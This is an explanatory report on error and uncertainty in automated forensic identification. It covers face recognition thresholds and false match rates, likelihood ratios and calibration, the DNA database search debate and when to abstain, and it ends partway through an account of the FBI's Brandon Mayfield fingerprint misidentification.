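# Uncertainty and error in AI systems that identify people: forensic evidence, human review and safeguards

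## How identification systems produce a suspect's name

Forensic identification means connecting a particular person with a trace of unknown origin, such as a face on a security camera, a fingerprint on a window frame or a few cells on a door handle. Software now does much of the searching. In 2024 police in England and Wales ran 252,798 face recognition searches on images gathered after an incident, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software returns a ranked list of people or a number. Police officers and forensic examiners use this result to name a suspect, which may lead to a warrant request and a prosecution, so a wrong name can put an innocent person in jail.

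### One face search, from camera to courtroom

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief. A detective takes a still from the footage as the *probe*, the image of unknown origin. In Britain, the detective sends it to a colleague trained in the software, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a *template*, a set of numbers that summarises the face. Two templates from one person should be close together, and two from different people far apart. This works imperfectly because the template doesn't depend only on the person. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, lists lighting, facial hair, cosmetics and expression among the inputs to the FBI's system. A picture of the thief in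 the shop will therefore produce a somewhat different template from a picture of him at the police station.

The software compares the probe's template with those in the *gallery*, the database of known people. British police use the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, the algorithm's measure of how alike the two images are. Scores often run from 0 to 1 but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the images show the same person. A score of 0.8 from another company's algorithm may mean something quite different.

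An operator can set a *threshold*, a score below which the software returns nobody. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, shows the effect of this setting on the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The gallery held another photograph of the person being searched for in 3,513 searches and did not in a further 3,914.

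| Threshold | Person in the gallery: software failed to return the right person | Person not in the gallery: software returned somebody anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 lets the system find nearly everyone who is in the database, but it also gives the detective the wrong person in about a third of searches for people who aren't. The test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, so results would probably be worse with a blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera.

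Some police searches use no threshold, meaning no minimum similarity score. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US standards agency, labels a search with a threshold "identification" and a search without one "investigation". The FBI's national photo system is built for investigation. It always returns between 2 and 50 photographs, and the number is 20 unless the requesting agency chooses another. If the person sought is not in the gallery, every photograph returned shows someone else, usually someone who looks similar, because the software selects for resemblance. Such a lookalike is called a *close non-match*, and large galleries tend to contain good ones. DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP recommend that police set a minimum score and override it only in emergencies, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of an FBI system that always returns a list.

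The *candidate list* goes to a human reviewer, who compares the probe with the candidates and may choose one or none. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit by the congressional watchdog, reports that FBI analysts passed on at most the top one or two photographs to the requesting agent. In Britain the operator hands a likely match to an investigating officer, who makes additional checks.

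Officially, the result is still only an *investigative lead*, which may direct inquiries but is not itself evidence of identity. The FBI forbids police to act on its candidate photographs alone. Under a Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet policy, a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause, the legal ground American police need to make an arrest or obtain a search warrant.

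A judge deciding on a warrant sees what the police put in the application, and they may leave out the face search. In a Cleveland murder case, police asked to search a suspect's home without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition, according to *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*, from the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group that took the defence's side. The trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

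Courts have not settled how much a match can support. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he arrived at the name, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). This is an early ruling, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Another federal judge had already dismissed a suit over a Detroit arrest because the plaintiff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The two rulings are compatible because the face search was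 only part of the reason for the Detroit arrest. They leave open how much corroboration is enough, and whether a second piece of evidence counts as independent if it merely repeats the resemblance that the software found.

### False matches and missed matches

Phones and passport gates also use templates and scores, but for an easier task. In a *one-to-one comparison*, someone claims to be a particular person, and the software checks the live face against that person's stored template. A police search is *one-to-many*, meaning that the software has no claimed identity to check and compares the face with the whole gallery. This is harder because every comparison is another chance for a stranger to score high, and a search of the Police National Database makes millions of them.

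For this reason, testers use two error rates. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The *false positive identification rate*, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a candidate. Even a very low false match rate can produce a serious false positive identification rate, because each search makes many comparisons.

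A false match puts the wrong person on the list. The National Physical Laboratory points out that this affects people whose photographs are in the database and does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe. A missed match leaves the right person off the list, which lets an offender go unnoticed. If the search has no threshold, a missed match can also hurt an innocent person, because the system still returns a list, made up entirely of lookalikes.

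The meaning of a published error rate depends on what it is a share of. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, and gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. Ten wrong alerts in 2,077 is about one in 200. The 0.0003% figure makes sense only as a share of all the faces that passed the cameras, about three million. For someone an officer has just stopped because of an alert, the relevant rate is one in 200. Neither rate applies to searches of stored photographs, where the images, gallery and settings differ.

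### Fingerprints and DNA

Automated fingerprint searches follow the same steps. The probe is usually a *latent print*, a chance impression that is generally invisible until a laboratory develops it. The FBI's system compares it with the prints of known people and returns candidates as leads, and an examiner at the agency that requested the search decides whether any is a positive identification. If none is, the FBI can keep the print in an Unsolved Latent File and check new records against it, so the search may produce a name long after the crime.

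The main difference between face and fingerprint searches is how the human reviewer's conclusion can be used. Under the FBI's rules, a candidate from a face search remains a lead until other evidence supports it, whereas a fingerprint examiner's conclusion is itself the identification and can be presented to a jury. Examiners have traditionally reported a *categorical conclusion*, "identified" or "excluded", with no degree of uncertainty.

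The laboratory turns a DNA sample into a *profile*, a string of numbers that records which variants a person carries at a standard set of places on the genome. Comparing profiles is fairly simple when the sample is clean and comes from one person. It is harder when the sample mixes DNA from several people, such as those who touched the same door handle, or is so small that some variants don't show up. Analysts working by hand used fixed cut-offs to decide which combinations of variants were possible, treated those combinations as equally probable, and often had to report an inconclusive result.

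*Probabilistic genotyping* software replaces the cut-offs with a statistical model. The model accounts for how DNA degrades and drops out, gives some combinations more weight than others, and calculates how strongly the sample supports the presence of a particular person's DNA. Laboratories can also search the FBI's national DNA database for matches to the inferred profiles. DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP, writing partly as users of the method, call it extensively validated and less subjective than the manual one. The software can also produce a figure for samples that an analyst would once have set aside, which makes the accuracy of that figure important.

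### Likelihood ratios and calibration

DNA software reports a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two traces come from one person than if they come from different people.

Suppose the staff of a café find a green tartan umbrella after closing and think of Anna, a regular who always carries one. If Anna left an umbrella behind, it would almost certainly be green tartan. If another customer did, the chance might be one in fifty. The find is therefore fifty times more probable if the umbrella is Anna's. This number, the likelihood ratio, is not the probability that the umbrella is hers, which also depends on how many customers came in. If there were four that day, she is very probably the owner. If there were five hundred, about ten others will have carried the same kind of umbrella, and the staff should want further reason before they ring her. A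 detective who has searched a gallery of millions has the same problem as the staff on the busy day, because many other people in the gallery may also match.

The fifty also depends on the staff's guess about how common green tartan umbrellas are. If a count at the door showed that one umbrella in five was green tartan, the staff should have said five. *Calibration* is how closely the stated strength of evidence matches how often such statements prove right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance. Another forecaster may be just as good at telling wetter days from drier ones but badly calibrated, because it rains on only 40 of every 100 days to which he gave a 70% chance.

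It is easy to confuse how well a face recognition system ranks candidates with how accurately its scores reflect the strength of a match. With no threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the gallery. Although this ranking is excellent, a detective can't tell from it how much weight a score of 0.8 deserves.

### Who acknowledges an error, and when

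Software can abstain by returning no answer. *Abstention* means reporting that the material does not support an answer, and this is one form of it. The FBI's algorithm checks whether a submitted image is good enough to search. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software could not extract a usable face from one selfie. An empty candidate list is more ambiguous, because the person may not be in the gallery or the photograph may have been too poor to score well. Operators can sometimes get a result after the software fails to return one. Cognitec's software lets them mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again. The laboratory did this for 28 probe images whose first results looked odd, including some where the software had not found the eyes.

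The person using the software can also raise doubts while the case is still open. A reviewer can reject every candidate, an examiner can report that a print is inconclusive, or a detective can tell the judge that the name came from a face search and explain what other evidence supports it. This takes some resistance to *automation bias*, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Because of this bias, DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP advise police to consider carefully whether reviewers should see similarity scores.

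Institutions are responsible for correcting past mistakes, and a police force whose software readily declines to name a suspect may still be slow to admit a wrong arrest. Detroit's police admitted that they had arrested the wrong suspect, and the city changed how it uses face recognition after that arrest and another. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it earlier about bias in the Police National Database's algorithm, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

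### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study covers the whole process from probe to court. Theoretical work can show what a calibrated statement about identity requires, but not whether any laboratory makes one. Official inquiries reconstruct particular failures in detail, often from internal files, but they cannot give an error rate because they start from a known failure. Measuring error rates requires testing examiners on samples with known answers, and the results are informative to the extent that the samples resemble casework and the examiners work as they normally would.

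Case reports of wrongful arrests show how an error in a candidate list led to someone being jailed, but they cover only errors that came to light. Tests of algorithms cover thousands of searches or more and usually leave out the human reviewer. Experiments on people include the reviewer's role and, by varying what participants see, can establish that a machine's suggestion changed a judgement, although usually no real suspect's liberty is at stake. Inspections and usage records document what police do with these systems, but seldom whether the name was right. Finding out whether a safeguard reduces errors requires counting errors with and without it.

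## What a calibrated statement about identity requires

A detective with a candidate list has to combine what the comparison of the pictures shows with who else could have been in the shop. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, treats the two separately.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance in favour for every three against, a probability of 25%. If E is the evidence from the comparison, then

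$$\frac{P(\text{same person}\mid E)}{P(\text{different people}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{same person})}{P(\text{different people})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{same person})}{P(E\mid\text{different people})}$$

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds after the comparison. The right side is the *prior odds*, the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the café, the likelihood ratio for the umbrella was 50. With four customers, all equally likely to have left it, the prior odds that Anna left it are 1 to 3 and the posterior odds are 50 to 3, a probability of 94%. With five hundred customers, the same ratio gives posterior odds of 50 to 499, a probability of 9%.

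In court, the forensic scientist provides the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury provides the prior odds, according to *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation*. An examiner who reports "identified" ignores this division. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* treats such a categorical conclusion as a posterior probability of 1, and reaching any posterior probability requires assuming some prior odds. The article lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that favour likelihood ratios.

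The statisticians Lund and Iyer object that Bayesian theory describes how a person revises their own beliefs, and doesn't justify an expert giving someone else a likelihood ratio to use. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. The objection has some merit, because a ratio can depend on assumptions that are for the court to make. The mathematical treatment in *Forensic identification* (2012) covers traits that are more common in some groups than in others.

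Suppose the culprit left a trace with a trait that 1 person in 10,000 has in the suspect's community and 1 in 100 has in a neighbouring one. The culprit was equally likely to come from either, the communities are large, and the suspect has the trait. If the court takes the culprit's trait as given and considers only how unlikely the suspect was to share it by chance, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. If the trait at the scene also counts as evidence, the ratio is about 200, because many more people in the neighbouring community could have left the trace. Both ratios lead to the same posterior odds if each is multiplied by the prior odds that belong with it. The prior odds for the ratio of 10,000 must already reflect that a culprit with this trait probably came from the neighbouring community. An expert who reports only the ratio of 10,000 has not told the jury which prior odds to use with it,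 and the jury needs that information.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

According to Morrison's *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion* (2013), a laboratory has to convert a similarity score before using it as a likelihood ratio.

The conversion starts with photographs of people whose identities the laboratory knows. The software compares many pairs that show one person and many that show two, and the laboratory records the scores. *Logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then fits a straight line to them:

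$$\log_{10} LR = a + b \times \text{score}$$

The regression predicts the odds that a pair shows the same person. If the laboratory gives same-person and different-person pairs equal total weight, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the predicted odds equal the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is −14 and b is 20 for sharp photographs. A score of 0.70 then gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither side, while 0.80 gives 100 and 0.85 gives 1,000. Blurred stills need a separate line. If their a is −7 and b is 10, a score of 0.80 gives a ratio of only 10. The known pairs should therefore resemble the case as closely as possible, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) recommends for a similar problem with texts. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*,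 adds that a ratio of 1,000 should be accurate for the case at hand and not just on average, which is hard to achieve if the same line is used for groups whose faces produce different scores.

The straight line fitted by logistic regression may also be the wrong shape, which can leave likelihood ratios far from perfectly calibrated. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration* defines perfect calibration as the case where "the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio". For example, if a system is perfectly calibrated, a ratio of 1,000 occurs 1,000 times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs.

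This is difficult to check when ratios are large. On the line for sharp photographs, a score of 0.95 gives a ratio of 100,000. Suppose the laboratory has 3,000 different-person pairs and none scored that high. The true rate of such scores between strangers may be one in a million, but it may also be one in 1,000, since at that rate 3,000 independent pairs would contain no such score about 5% of the time. The data therefore can't support a ratio much above 1,000, even though the line gives 100,000.

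Laboratories therefore cap their likelihood ratios. Geradts used caps known as ELUB (empirical lower and upper bounds). More validation data allow a higher cap, but the number of pairs can overstate how much data there is. Photographs of 1,000 people make nearly 500,000 different-person pairs, but these reuse the same faces, so they provide much less information than 500,000 independent comparisons.

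Uncertainty about how common a trait is lowers the likelihood ratio, even without a cap. If the best estimate is that 1 person in 1,000 has the trait, and the standard deviation of that estimate is also 1 in 1,000, the mathematics in *Forensic identification* gives a ratio of 500 instead of 1,000. The ratio falls because finding the trait in the culprit is evidence that it is more common than estimated. An expert who ignores this uncertainty overstates the case against the suspect.

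### Scoring the ratios

To test its likelihood ratios, a laboratory needs further pairs with known answers. The usual measure is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define as follows:

$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

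The first sum runs over the N<sub>s</sub> same-person pairs and the second over the N<sub>d</sub> different-person pairs. Each term is a penalty in bits. For a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the penalty is log<sub>2</sub>(1.001), or about 0.001 bits, if the pair is the same person, and log<sub>2</sub>(1,001), or about 10 bits, if it is two different people, nearly 7,000 times as much. A ratio of 2 on a different-person pair gets a penalty of only 1.6 bits, so a strongly misleading ratio is penalized much more than a weakly misleading one.

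A ratio of 1 receives a penalty of one bit for either kind of pair. A system that always reports 1 therefore has a Cllr of 1, and a perfect system has a Cllr of 0. Cllr can exceed 1, and a court would do better to ignore a system with such a score. In the publications that van Lierop and colleagues reviewed, Cllr values for face comparison ranged from 0.12 to 1.66.

Cllr combines two kinds of failure. For example, software might sort pairs into "high" and "low", putting all 1,000 same-person pairs in "high", along with 10 of the 1,000 different-person pairs. A "high" result is then 100 times as common for same-person pairs, so the correct likelihood ratio is 100. Reporting 100 for "high" and 0 for "low" gives a Cllr of 0.040. If the laboratory instead reports 1,000 for "high", Cllr rises to 0.051, and if it reports a million, to 0.100. The sorting is the same in all three cases, so changing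 the reported ratios cannot bring Cllr below 0.040. That minimum is the *discrimination loss*, and any excess over it is the *calibration loss*.

A system with a low calibration loss can still be useless. One that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated but gives a court no information. A low Cllr isn't quite enough either, because the measure gives equal weight to evidence that wrongly incriminates and evidence that wrongly exonerates, which van Lierop and colleagues consider debatable in forensic work. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains that Cllr also amounts to a test at prior odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds on any one person in a large gallery are tiny by comparison.

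Logistic regression minimises a quantity very similar to Cllr, according to *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013). A line fitted this way will therefore tend to look well calibrated on the pairs used to fit it, so a fair test needs different pairs.

### Similarity and typicality

A similarity score doesn't account for how common the shared features are, which a good examiner would consider. Two black umbrellas may look as alike as two green tartan ones, but the tartan pair is much stronger evidence because fewer people carry them. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, distinguishes two kinds of likelihood ratio on this basis.

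A *feature-based* ratio uses the measurements themselves. Its numerator is the probability of the trace's measurements if the trace came from the suspect's source, which expresses similarity. Its denominator is the probability of those measurements if the trace came from a random alternative source, which expresses typicality. A *score-based* ratio first reduces the two sets of measurements to one number for how different they are, then calibrates that number. A match on a rare feature therefore gives the same ratio as an equally close match on a common one.

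A laboratory can recover part of the lost information by comparing the probe with a few hundred unrelated faces and lowering the probe's scores if it resembles many of them. Geradts tried this with 600 faces. A full feature-based ratio takes more work because it needs a realistic model of how every measurement varies. The standard *two-level model* assumes that repeated measurements of one source follow a bell curve, and that differences between sources do too. Real data often don't fit these curves, and the resulting ratios can be badly calibrated.

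Vergeer tested a remedy on glass, which is simpler than faces, using measurements of 18 chemical elements in 1,053 panels. Vergeer trained the two-level model as a neural network, adjusting its parameters to lower Cllr directly, and allowed for uncertainty about how much measurements of the same panel vary. Each of 21 random splits used a third of the panels for training, a third for selecting the best version, and a third for testing.

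The best version had an average Cllr of 0.034. An earlier feature-based method had reached 0.15 on comparable German casework glass. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's existing system, which corrects the output of a two-level model afterwards, still did better, with 0.022. After this correction, the ratio can no longer be read simply as similarity divided by typicality. Vergeer accepts that this doesn't matter for making decisions, since any well-calibrated number will do. Feature-based ratios could in principle perform better because they use more of the information, but on this evidence they haven't yet done so for glass, and a face template typically contains hundreds of numbers, compared with 18 for glass.

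In the median run on glass, the new model had an excellent Cllr of 0.0225. But at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, it did worse than a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, because it gave very large ratios to a few pairs from different panels. These rare errors hardly affect the average at even odds, but they dominate it when nearly every comparison is between different sources, as in a database search. Capping the ratios limits their effect.

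### One search of a million faces

Suppose a gallery holds one photograph of each of 1,000,000 people, and the software returns every candidate above its threshold. The false match rate is one in a million. If the person in the probe is in the gallery, the software finds them 90% of the time. The detective thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is in the gallery.

In 1,000 such searches, the right person is in the gallery 500 times, and the software returns that person 450 times. Each search also makes about a million comparisons with strangers, which produce one false candidate on average, or 1,000 across all the searches. Of the 1,450 candidates returned, 450 (31%) are correct.

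Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A score above the threshold is 900,000 times as probable for the right person as for a stranger (0.9 divided by one in a million). The prior odds on any one person in the gallery are about 1 to 2,000,000, so the posterior odds are 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. This candidate is still probably the wrong person, despite a likelihood ratio of 900,000.

The detective can be a little more confident in a candidate if the search returns only one. When false candidates average one per search, about 37% of searches return no false candidates and about 37% return exactly one. The right person therefore appears alone in about 166 of the 1,000 searches (37% of the 450 that return the right person). A single wrong person appears in about 202 (37% of the 550 in which the right person was absent or missed). A sole candidate is therefore correct in 166 of 368 cases,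 or 45%.

| Situation | All candidates: share correct | Sole candidate: chance correct |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 31% | 45% |
| 10% chance that the person is in the gallery | 8% | 9% |
| 90% chance that the person is in the gallery | 45% | 81% |
| Gallery of 2,000,000, other figures unchanged | 18% | 29% |
| False match rate of one in ten million | 82% | 89% |

These figures assume that false matches occur independently and at the same rate for everyone, and that everyone in the gallery is equally likely to be the culprit before the search. Real galleries contain brothers who look alike, and error rates vary with image quality and between groups of people. The chance that the person is enrolled is usually a guess, and the table shows how much the figures change with it.

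The calculation also uses only the fact that a score passed the threshold, although a score far above the threshold should receive a higher ratio than one just over it. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* criticises a similar shortcut, in which researchers calculate ratios from examiners' verdicts of "identification" because those are the data available from studies.

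Enlarging a gallery with a million people who are unlikely to have committed the crime makes a sole match less reliable. For software that never misses anyone, *Forensic identification* shows that the odds of a sole match being correct equal the odds that the culprit is in the gallery, divided by the expected number of false matches. Doubling the gallery doubles the expected number of false matches, so it makes a sole match more reliable only if it more than doubles the odds that the culprit is enrolled. If the chance of enrolment was 50%, it would have to rise above two thirds.

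### Does a database search weaken the match?

Statisticians have argued since the 1990s over a closely related question, whether the likelihood ratio for a DNA match should change if police found the suspect by searching a database. If police already suspected him before the match, the ratio is roughly 1/p, where p is the probability that a random person would match the trace.

Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, uses a card trick to explain why many people think the likelihood ratio for a DNA match should shrink when the match was found by searching a database. It is impressive when a magician sets a card aside before a spectator names one and the two cards match, but anyone can find a named card by looking through the pack. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the ratio by the number of people in the database. A ratio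 of a billion, found by searching the 14 million convicted felons in the FBI's database, would fall to about 70.

*The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) recounts how the statistician Stockmarr reached a similar result in 1999 by another route. Stockmarr considered it improper to test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, and the hypothesis "this man left the trace" exists only because the search picked him out. Police could have stated the hypothesis "the person who left the trace is in the database" before the search. For a database of n people with a single match, the likelihood ratio for this second hypothesis is 1/(np).

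Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argue that the search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger. The court is trying one man and not the whole database, and the evidence is that he matches and that the others in the database don't. Each person ruled out leaves fewer alternatives. In a population of N people, all equally likely beforehand to be the source, the ratio becomes

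$$LR=\frac{1}{p}\left(1+\frac{n-1}{N-n}\right)$$

Their best example is a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person must be the source, yet dividing the weight of the evidence by the size of the database would make the match worthless. They also imagine a suspect whom police found by other means and whose DNA matches. If searching a database weakened the evidence, his lawyer could demand a search and then argue that finding no other match had damaged the prosecution's case.

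The two sides agree more than this suggests, because they apply their ratios to different prior odds. If the million-person gallery again holds half of a population of two million, but the test always finds the source when he is in it, Stockmarr's ratio is 1. The prior odds that the source is in the gallery are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are also 1 to 1. Balding and Donnelly's ratio is about 2,000,000, and the prior odds that this particular man is the source are about 1 to 2,000,000, so the posterior odds are again 1 to 1. Either way, the sole match has a 50% chance of being right.

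The danger is in combining a ratio from one side with prior odds from the other. Pawitan, who thinks both sides are partly wrong, keeps 1/p and multiplies it by the odds that the source is in the database. In this example the product is a million to one. Pawitan presents it as a likelihood ratio, not a probability, but a juror who took it for the odds that the matched man is the source would be wrong by a factor of a million.

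Pawitan also objects that the formula favoured by Balding and Donnelly's side still gives a large ratio when the source can't be in the database, for example because everyone in it is a newborn baby. This seems to me a fault only if the ratio is used without prior odds. The prior odds that a baby is the source are zero, so the posterior odds are also zero, however large the ratio.

Storvik and Egeland attribute the disagreement to which searches are counted. With the same numbers, about 18% of all searches end with a single match to the wrong person. Among only the searches that end with a single match, the match is to the wrong person 50% of the time. A police force comparing search policies might care about the 18%, but the relevant figure for a man on trial because of a single match is 50%.

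Balding and Donnelly's ratio is the relevant one for his case, and *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) describes their conclusion as the prevailing view. The case against him may still be weak. Balding and Donnelly point out that there may be no other evidence against a suspect found by a search, which leaves the overall case much weaker than one that began with other evidence.

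If the sole match in this example came from a full DNA profile with a match probability of one in a billion, it would be right 99.9% of the time, ignoring laboratory errors. At one in a million, the rate assumed for the face search, the chance that the match is right depends largely on the prior odds.

### When to give no answer

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't determine whether anyone should act on it. That depends on the costs of being wrong. Let P be the posterior probability that the candidate is the right person, C<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false identification and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed one. Naming the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − P)C<sub>F</sub>, and not naming him has an expected cost of P × C<sub>M</sub>. Naming is the better choice when

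$$\frac{P}{1-P}>\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

If a false identification is ten times as bad as a missed one, the posterior odds must exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, to justify an identification. The likelihood-ratio threshold is the required odds divided by the prior odds. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) describes this direct link between the harm of each error and the threshold as a main advantage of calibrated ratios. If the system overstates its ratios tenfold, a candidate who appears to be at 10 to 1 is really at 1 to 1, so one in two such identifications will be wrong instead of one in eleven.

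Abstention is a third choice with its own cost, C<sub>A</sub>, such as the time that further inquiries take. The best policy is to name the candidate if P is above 1 − C<sub>A</sub>/C<sub>F</sub>, rule him out if P is below C<sub>A</sub>/C<sub>M</sub>, and abstain in between. Suppose a false identification costs 100, a missed one 10 and an abstention 2. The system should name the candidate if P is above 98%, rule him out if it is below 20%, and otherwise abstain. The option to abstain raises the threshold for naming someone from 91% to 98%, because the alternative to a doubtful identification now has a lower cost. If the cost of abstaining were high enough, the middle range would disappear.

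On these costs, abstention is clearly right for the sole candidate from the million-person gallery, at 45%. If the prior odds for one person in the gallery are 1 to 2,000,000, a comparison would need a likelihood ratio of about 98 million to reach 98%. A system that caps its ratios at 1,000 could not reach 98% from this search alone and would need further evidence.

How much other evidence can add depends on how it relates to the search. Suppose a witness saw the thief, and such witnesses pick out the right man's photograph 60% of the time and a random stranger's 1% of the time. A positive identification then seems to have a likelihood ratio of 60, which would raise the probability for the sole candidate from 45% to 98%. But the search selects people who resemble the thief, so an innocent candidate would be a lookalike rather than a random stranger. If witnesses pick out such a lookalike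 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 45% to 55%.

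## What inquiries into fingerprint and hair errors found

In March 2004, the FBI searched a very large fingerprint gallery and got a close non-match, which three examiners mistook for a match. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the mistake in unusual detail. Spanish police had found the man who left the print, so investigators could check each feature the FBI had relied on against the finger that made it, which is often impossible in reviews of forensic errors.

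### The Mayfield identification

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI through Interpol.

Terry Green, an FBI supervisor, marked seven features on one of these prints and searched three databases. The FBI's system held the prints of more than 47 million people, and each search returned up to 20 candidates. The fourth candidate from the criminal file was the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were there because of an arrest as a teenager. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Green decided that this finger was the source of the print before he knew the candidate's name. He then stopped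 comparing the print with the other candidates, which was normal practice.

John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, already knew Green's conclusion when he verified the identification on 19 March. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, also agreed, although the upper left part of the print matched nothing in Mayfield's prints and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Two more examiners looked informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison. A further "peer review" covered the report's format, not the comparison.

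The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and later secretly searched his home and office. It learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. It found no record that he had recently left the country. In April an FBI supervisor wrote that there was "no corroborating evidence linking Mayfield to the bombing". The FBI nevertheless told a judge that Mayfield might have travelled under a false name, since there were no travel records in his own.

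This reasoning follows from treating a match as certain. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can lower a probability of 1. After the laboratory reported a "100% identification", agents who believed it had to find another explanation for the missing travel records, which they should have counted as evidence against the match.

On 13 April Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later the FBI Laboratory told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification, though it had not found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners presented the FBI's case in Madrid on 21 April. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but could not reconcile the differences, and they agreed only to look again. The FBI's representative in Madrid reported that they all "seemed satisfied", and the FBI used similar words in its application for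 a warrant. The Inspector General found that the judge had apparently concluded, wrongly, that Spain had accepted the identification.

The FBI had planned to ask Mayfield for an interview in late May or June. After journalists began asking about an American suspect, it arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a status that allows the authorities to hold someone whose testimony they need. Officials told the Inspector General that they did not have enough evidence to charge him.

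The judge then ordered an outside examination. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses from three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's, citing 16 corresponding features, though he called the comparison "quite difficult". On the same day the FBI learned that Spanish police had matched the print to the right middle finger of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, after two weeks. A prosecutor told the court that the government still considered the print his.

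The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised on 24 May, but it did not yet accept that the print was Daoud's. Four examiners had worked through the night without reaching agreement, and one of them, Stephen Meagher, decided to declare the print of "no value" for identification. This abstention did further harm because it failed to clear Mayfield and undermined the Spanish identification of Daoud. In June the FBI reversed itself again, and three examiners each charted about 20 points of similarity with Daoud's finger.

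### What caused the error

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* identifies six main causes. It sorts fingerprint detail into the same three levels that examiners use: overall ridge flow, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and tiny features such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges.

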